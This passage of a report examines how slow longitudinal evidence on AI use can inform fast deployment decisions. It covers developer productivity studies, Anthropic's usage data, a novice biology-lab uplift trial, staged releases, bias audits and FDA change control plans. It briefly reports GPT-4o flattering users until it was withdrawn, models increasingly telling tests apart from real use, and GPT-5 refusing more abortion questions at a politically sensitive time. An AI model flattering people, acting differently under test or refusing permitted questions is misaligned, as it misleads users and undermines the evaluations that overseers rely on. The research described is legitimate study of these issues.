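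Logs from two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, showed when each developer started using AI. The study compared each developer's output before and after that date, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The main analysis covered 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted either tool.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise was common to the whole company. In He and colleagues' preferred analysis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 46% above its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The later growth is harder to interpret, because developers who submit more code also use AI more.

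The estimated average effect of adoption on output ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The two lowest estimates came from methods that compare new users only with developers who hadn't started yet, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect in early 2026 to the period itself. They call their results strong evidence that AI raised output. That seems a little generous given the two lowest estimates, although output was flat before adoption, as the design requires.

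Anthropic released three leading models during the study: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The tool logs did not record which model a developer used. He and colleagues tried to estimate how much output jumped after each release, then tested the method with an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method was picking up a general rise in AI use.

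They think even a log of which model each developer used would probably not have solved this, because developers adopted each release over several months while also using AI more. A version log is necessary for a panel, but it can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice if everyone gains both at the same time. To separate them, the company would have had to keep some randomly chosen developers on the older model.

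Pull requests can be counted regardless of model version, since developers submitted them before AI tools existed. They were also the company's public target, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so splitting probably doesn't explain the increase in pull requests. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reversed earlier changes did not rise, though this measure would miss damage to the code that takes longer to appear.

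### What Anthropic can follow over time

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs that people get better at using AI. It used conversations from one week in February to compare users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the more experienced users, and about 4 points higher after adjusting for task, model, country and other differences.

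This was a comparison of different people at one time. Anthropic notes that it couldn't observe users who had signed up a year earlier and since left. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, an average of 60%. Six months later, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second remain:

(40 × 70 + 10 × 50) / 50 = 66%

The average has risen by 6 points although nobody has improved. Tracking the same accounts from sign-up would show whether people learned or the less successful ones left.

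In April, Anthropic (2026) launched a monthly survey that invites a new random group of users each time, so it can track changes in average opinion but not in any one person's views. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. People who delegated more work to Claude were about as likely as others to say that they were learning more with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since people assessed themselves, and self-assessments can be wrong. The Turkish students who practised with GPT-4, for example, misjudged how much they had learned.

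Anthropic already has much of what a panel needs. It can link survey answers to sessions, and its June report compares sessions that used the same class of model. To follow the same people over time, it could invite some of each month's respondents back every quarter and give them a short test of what they can do without Claude.

Anthropic has followed individuals more closely among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This study and He and colleagues' are probably the closest that published work from 2026 comes to following the same users across model versions. But Wilmers and colleagues don't report separate results for each model version, and they work for the company they studied, which sells the product.

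### From merged code to an effect on people

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate how much more research each person was producing, in a 2026 note that gives his own view and not METR's. His simplest formula is:

U = M^β

U is the multiple by which a researcher's output has grown, M is the growth in code, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The second and third rows of the next table apply Kwa's formula to other values of β, and the other rows give his own results.

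| Assumption | Researcher's output, as a multiple of the pre-AI level |
|---|---|
| Half of time spent coding, every line equally valuable | 2.8 |
| 30% of time spent coding | 1.9 |
| 70% of time spent coding | 4.3 |
| Half of time spent coding, AI helps less with important code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| As in the row above, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The 1.83 figure comes from only ten developers in METR's first trial, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research, but they may write extra code because it has become easy or enjoyable. He cites colleagues at METR who built a tool to display the links between a project's tasks, which they wouldn't have written by hand. On the other hand, all the figures assume that AI helps only with code. Kwa's best guess is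 about 2.5.

A company's progress depends on computing power as well as on its researchers' output. Using another researcher's rough formula, Kwa estimates that if researchers produce 2.83 times as much, the company's research moves 1.77 times as fast. So a company could report eight times as much code while its research moved less than twice as fast, even if the records were accurate.

*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, by Rai, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing puts the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baseline and the group of people differ from those behind the earlier figure, so the two figures don't form a trend. Putting 45 into the same formula would give 6.7, but one can't tell from the filing's count whether engineers achieve that much more or whether each line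 is worth less. To find out, Anthropic would need to measure what people accomplish, for example by randomly assigning researchers to different models for the same project.

### Access, missing users and privacy

The strongest objection to these panels is that the provider decides who may study its users and what they may publish. Outside researchers can reduce the problem by registering their questions in advance, as OpenAI and MIT did for their trial, and by securing publication rights before they see any results. The company that supplied data to He and colleagues took no part in the analysis or writing, though it doesn't allow them to share the data. Such agreements protect a study that goes ahead, but they don't help if a provider refuses to allow one or chooses when to release figures. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public Economic Index page still gave June 26 as the date of its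 last update.

Users also leave, and many use several products. When an account becomes inactive, its owner may have stopped depending on AI or may have moved to a competitor. The provider can keep surveying people who leave and ask everyone which other AI products they use. In a holdout experiment, it should still count people who leave in the group they were randomly assigned to.

Privacy limits what researchers can link and check. Automatic labels protect users, but researchers who can't read the conversations can't easily find out why a label was wrong. Phang and colleagues were able to examine conversations more closely in the trial because participants had agreed to it. A provider could ask some panel members for fuller access, though those who agree may use AI for less private things.

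A panel of users can't include people who never use the product, so it can compare version 1 with version 2 but not either version with no AI. To measure the effect of having AI at all, researchers could recruit non-users separately and offer a random half of them a free subscription.

### Independent options

Researchers can study AI use without a provider's cooperation, but each method gives them only part of a panel.

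| Method | What it follows | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer-run panel | Staff at one organisation | Links to real work | Staff may feel watched, and the employer controls access |
| Donated data | People who share their chat histories | Real conversations from several products | Donors may differ from other users and may delete things first |
| Recruited panel | A sample of the population | Non-users, and people who switch products | Participants may misremember their use and rarely know the version |
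| Outside monitoring | Models | Dates and details of changes in behaviour | Any information about people |

Employers may soon find such panels easier to set up. Anthropic has added short surveys to Claude for business customers, who can write their own questions and export the answers, according to Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують*. One standard question is what would break or slow down if Claude disappeared tomorrow. An employer who repeated the survey and linked the answers to work records would have most of what a panel requires, although staff might hesitate to tell their employer that they depend on AI.

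Researchers can collect donated conversations by asking people to download and share their chat history, or by offering free access to a chatbot in return. The WildChat project offered free access and collected about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. It recorded which model answered, but the users were anonymous, so researchers couldn't survey them later. A donation study designed as a panel would ask the same people for new downloads and test results every few months.

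Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for the last method in the table. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, they say two decades of social media research show that companies can't be relied on to provide data. Their system, AI Watchman, sends models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In 2025, it found that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, and that the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They don't claim to know the cause.

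Monitoring has to start before anyone knows what will matter, because researchers can't test a model on new questions after its provider has changed or withdrawn it. Monitoring also misses some of what people see, since many chatbots now adapt their answers using information stored about each user.

A team without access to a provider could combine monitoring with a recruited panel. If weekly tests showed that a chatbot had begun to refuse more medical questions in March, the team could compare how the chatbot's users and non-users sought health advice before and after that month. The comparison would again depend on parallel trends and would be weaker than a randomised holdout, because people choose whether to use the chatbot.

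## Whether slow evidence can inform fast deployment decisions

A team that notices a change in a chatbot's answers in March may not be able to publish its effects on users until the following spring. By then the provider will probably have replaced the model again, and many people who could have used the result will have already made their decisions. How much the delay matters depends on what they were deciding.

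### Four decisions with different deadlines

People use "deployment decision" for at least four choices. The periods in the table are rough.

| Decision | Who decides | How long the choice usually lasts | Evidence available in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a version | The AI provider | Months | Benchmarks, expert testing, short trials |
| Adopting a tool | An employer, school or hospital | A contract of a year or more | Short tests of this version, long studies of earlier ones |
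| Setting safeguards | The provider or the organisation using the tool | Often several versions | Usage records, long studies of earlier versions |
| Writing rules | Legislators and regulators | Years | Long studies of several versions |

A provider about to release a version can't know what six months of use does to people, because nobody has used it for six months. An employer has a little more time to decide, but its contract will cover versions that don't exist yet, so studies of earlier versions are the only long-term evidence it can get.

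Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on use, and standing instructions, such as one for an AI tutor to give hints. A provider can carry them over from one version to the next, so a study of an old version can still improve the safeguards on a new one.

Rules last longer than individual deployment decisions, but they can become outdated as AI changes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.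 Rules can also produce new evidence. According to Paskov and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly.

### The case that late evidence misleads

A study published after a model version has been retired can't help anyone decide whether to release that version. Critics can make the stronger complaint that the study may do harm. Models mostly get more capable, so old results tend to understate what people can do with the current model. METR's first experiment found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but within a year its estimates suggested a speedup. A company that relied on the first result in 2026 would probably have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

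Findings of no effect are especially risky because readers can easily take "We found no significant difference with these models" to mean "AI doesn't help with this", and a reader who wants reassurance has little reason to check the dates. A provider can also cite an old study that favours its product while dismissing an unfavourable one on the grounds that the model has changed.

Long studies also use money and expert time. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot with ten people, say such studies can take months to plan and run. The same staff could have tested every new model in that time.

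### What late evidence can still change

Without a study, decision-makers still make judgments, based on guesses, benchmark scores and the provider's claims. A late study can improve those judgments even if it tested an old version, as long as the cause of the effect it found still applies.

A long study can also reveal harms that take months to develop, such as a loss of skill. Standard tests can miss even harms that appear immediately. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar. A short test can catch this problem, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

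People can learn from slow studies what to look for in new models. The Oxford researchers found in their trial that users often left out important symptoms, so a hospital could test whether each new model asks about them. That test takes an afternoon, but the hospital might not have thought of it without the trial.

A long study can also show whether a fast test is useful. If benchmark scores rise but people's outcomes don't improve, decision-makers should give the benchmark less weight next time.

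### What a late study is worth

If a model version is in use for 6 months and a study of it takes 12, the study has no direct value, because no one is still using the version when the result appears.

The study may still help with later versions:

value = months of use left × loss avoided per month × share that carries over × chance of changing the decision

Suppose people use successors for 24 months after publication. The right decision about the original version would have avoided a loss of 1 unit a month, where a unit might be a million dollars' worth of harm. Half of that benefit carries over, and there is a 0.2 chance that the study changes what the provider does:

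24 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.4 units

On these assumptions, the study is worth doing if it costs less than 2.4 units. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2.4 |
| A new version every six months halves the carry-over again | 6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) × 0.2 | 1.1 |
| The provider almost never changes course | 24 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.24 |
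| The study takes 4 months instead of 12 | (2 + 30 × 0.5) × 0.2 | 3.4 |
| There is also a 0.1 chance that the study leads to a worse decision, costing 1 unit a month | 2.4 − 24 × 0.1 | 0 |

Critics and defenders mostly disagree about whether findings carry over to newer models and about the risk of seriously misleading people, shown in the last row. Even a one in ten chance of misleading people that badly is enough to eliminate a study's expected value. Clearly stating which model version was studied and the limits of the finding should reduce that risk and takes little effort.

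Speed matters less than one might expect. Cutting the study from 12 months to four adds 1 unit of value, but only 0.4 of that comes from the two months left on the original version. The shorter study might also miss harms that develop slowly. If that reduced its chance of changing the decision from 0.2 to below about 0.14, the 12-month study would be worth more.

The calculation covers a single provider. A finding that students learn less when an AI tutor gives them full answers could matter to every company that makes AI tutors, so a public funder should count the benefit to all of them.

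### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests both positions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the work of producing a virus over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

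| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

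The result is more informative as a difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, which excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. A company hoping to train novices would care about this difference, while an official worried about a rare catastrophe would also care about the ratio, because one extra success could be enough to cause one.

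Hong and colleagues also found some signs of a benefit, so it would be too strong to conclude that AI made no difference. In an unplanned analysis, they combined all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if their model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

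Critics of slow evidence can point out that the trial couldn't have informed the decision to release GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, and participants could use it for only about the last two weeks of the trial. The result came out on February 18, 2026, a little over six months after the release. That is fast for a trial, but OpenAI had removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT five days earlier. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They expect both the technology and people's skill in using it to improve.

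Defenders of slow studies can point to the forecasts made before the trial. Informed people expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their estimate of the rate without AI was almost twice the actual figure. A short trial would also have missed how opinions changed over the eight weeks. Between weeks 2 and 8, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

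AI companies have already acted on faster evidence than longitudinal studies provide. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. It says that results from a test of virology troubleshooting influenced such decisions. Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on their own. This quick test suggested that novices got much less out of the models than the models could do alone.

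The trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be cautious. They said they couldn't rule out a meaningful benefit to novices, and the trial can't rule one out either, because its confidence interval reaches 2.62. The trial also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so it can't show how much protection those filters add.

Whether the result carries over to 2026 models depends on why people failed. Improved written advice might not help much if they lacked hands-on skill, but a more accurate model could help a lot if the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, based on an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A lack of hands-on skill therefore wasn't the only barrier. The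 paper's summary chart shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026.

This is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to newer models. It doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because no novices used the newer models and people don't always benefit from better answers. But developers can use the conversations as a realistic set of questions to test each new model within days. They could then run another laboratory trial only when a model does much better on those questions.

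Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance. When they were designing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to disappear with o1. Because they had recorded the error, they knew what to check in the next model, which they couldn't have learned from a pass rate based on ten people. But a description of how AI helps can't show how often it helps, and decisions about serious risks also need some estimate of how often.

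### Acting before the evidence arrives

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the dilemma, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed it in advice on state policy.

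Being able to reverse a measure matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a model causes 1 unit of harm a month. A safeguard would prevent all of that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 0.2 units a month, and a study will establish in 12 months whether the model causes the harm.

Waiting for the study: 0.3 × 12 × 1 = 3.6 units of expected harm

Acting now: 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 units of cost

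Acting now is better, even though the harm probably isn't real. But suppose that, if the study finds no harm, the safeguard still stays in place for another five years. That adds 0.7 × 60 × 0.2 = 8.4 units and makes acting early the much worse choice. An early measure is easier to defend if it comes with a date or a finding that would end it.

A developer can prepare for evidence by making an if-then commitment, a promise to take certain measures if a test shows that a model has reached a certain capability. The 2025 edition of the report also describes stricter frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. If the evidence is missing, a developer can still release the model under an if-then commitment, but not under these frameworks.

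Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. They say evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because there is little incident reporting or monitoring. There is also no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. If-then commitments depend on the tests that trigger them, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

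### Releasing in stages

A staged release turns one large decision into several smaller ones. Suppose a new version causes 1 unit of harm a month when everyone uses it. If the provider gives it to 10% of users for two months, notices the harm and stops, the total harm is about 0.2 units instead of 2. A two-month trial would miss a harm that takes six months to appear. To catch it, the provider could keep a random holdout group on the old version after the wider launch.

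Providers can reverse a release quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its own evaluations had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the update had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The usefulness of a staged release therefore depends on which outcomes the provider measures, and user approval is a poor measure of whether a model flatters people.

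A developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights, because people can copy them and keep using the model. Even with a hosted model, going back to an older version doesn't restore a skill that users have already lost. The GPT-4o episode shows that a provider can limit how long people use a faulty update, but not that staged releases reduce slow harms.

### Re-testing after a date or after a change

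Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit. Facchini notes that an audit counts as evidence for up to a year, which assumes the tool behaves much the same throughout.

His own audits of start-up funding decisions, which the New York law doesn't cover, show what can go wrong. If the four models he tested in September 2025 had received one-year certificates, three would have become unavailable three and a half to four months before the certificates expired. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available, but its pattern of bias had changed.

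There is little evidence that New York's audits have made hiring fairer. In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes. The trigger could be a retirement notice, an announcement that the provider will redirect requests to another model, or a change in the identifier of the system that produced an answer. On July 1, 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. On October 8, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers could keep using the old name, so they would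 not have learned of the switch from the answers.

Audits triggered by a change work only if someone notices the change. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's answers, but it doesn't give dates. An organisation should also run a small test on a fixed schedule. Facchini's data show why an annual audit can become outdated before the next one is due, but he didn't test whether audits triggered by changes reduce bias. He also calls for providers to state in every answer which model produced it.

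Notice periods determine how much time there is to re-test. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of five providers and of Together AI, a hosting platform he used for DeepSeek's models.

| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | What happened to a model he tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
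| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement of a tested model |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek V3.1, notice given unknown |

In the two cases he could check, the notice was half as long as promised. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. None of the contracts he read guarantees a stable model or a particular notice period. The promises are in documentation that the companies can edit.

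Facchini also objects that no notice period lasts a full year, but that seems to be the wrong standard. If a change triggers a new audit, the notice has to last only as long as the audit takes, provided the successor is already available to test. One of his runs of 5,400 requests took little more than an hour, so even two weeks could be enough to repeat an automated audit, though not a long study of people.

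Developers could help researchers plan longitudinal studies by announcing, at release, the earliest date they might retire a model. Anthropic, for example, says it won't retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, a year after its release. With such a date, researchers who start soon after a release could plan a six-month exposure, although the developer might still change filters or default settings during that time.

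### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more formal way to handle updates. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks and benefits it foresees. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new approval, as long as it follows the plan.

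Suppose a company sells software that marks growths during a colonoscopy and wants to retrain it every year on new images. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 92% of the growths in a reference set without raising more false alarms than the current version. The company could release a version that found 94% with fewer false alarms to hospitals at once, but not one that found 90%. To have the software diagnose a different disease, the company would have to go back to the FDA.

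This resembles a trial of principles, because the manufacturer decides in advance which changes leave the treatment essentially the same. But the FDA checks that decision before the manufacturer makes the change, while researchers running a trial usually decide on their own.

Such plans suit a company that controls its own model and improves it in predictable ways. A company that builds a medical assistant on another provider's general-purpose model can specify tests for the next model, but it can't list everything the provider will change. The company would also need the old model to remain available until the new one had passed.

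The plans let companies improve approved devices without a fresh review for each update. No published comparison appears to show whether this makes patients better or worse off. The tests in a plan usually measure the software's performance, which is a surrogate outcome for patients' health. A new version of the software could pass every test in the invented plan and still make doctors worse at detection when they work without it, the possible harm that the Polish colonoscopy study raised. The plan would detect this only if it also required the manufacturer to track doctors' unaided performance after each major update.
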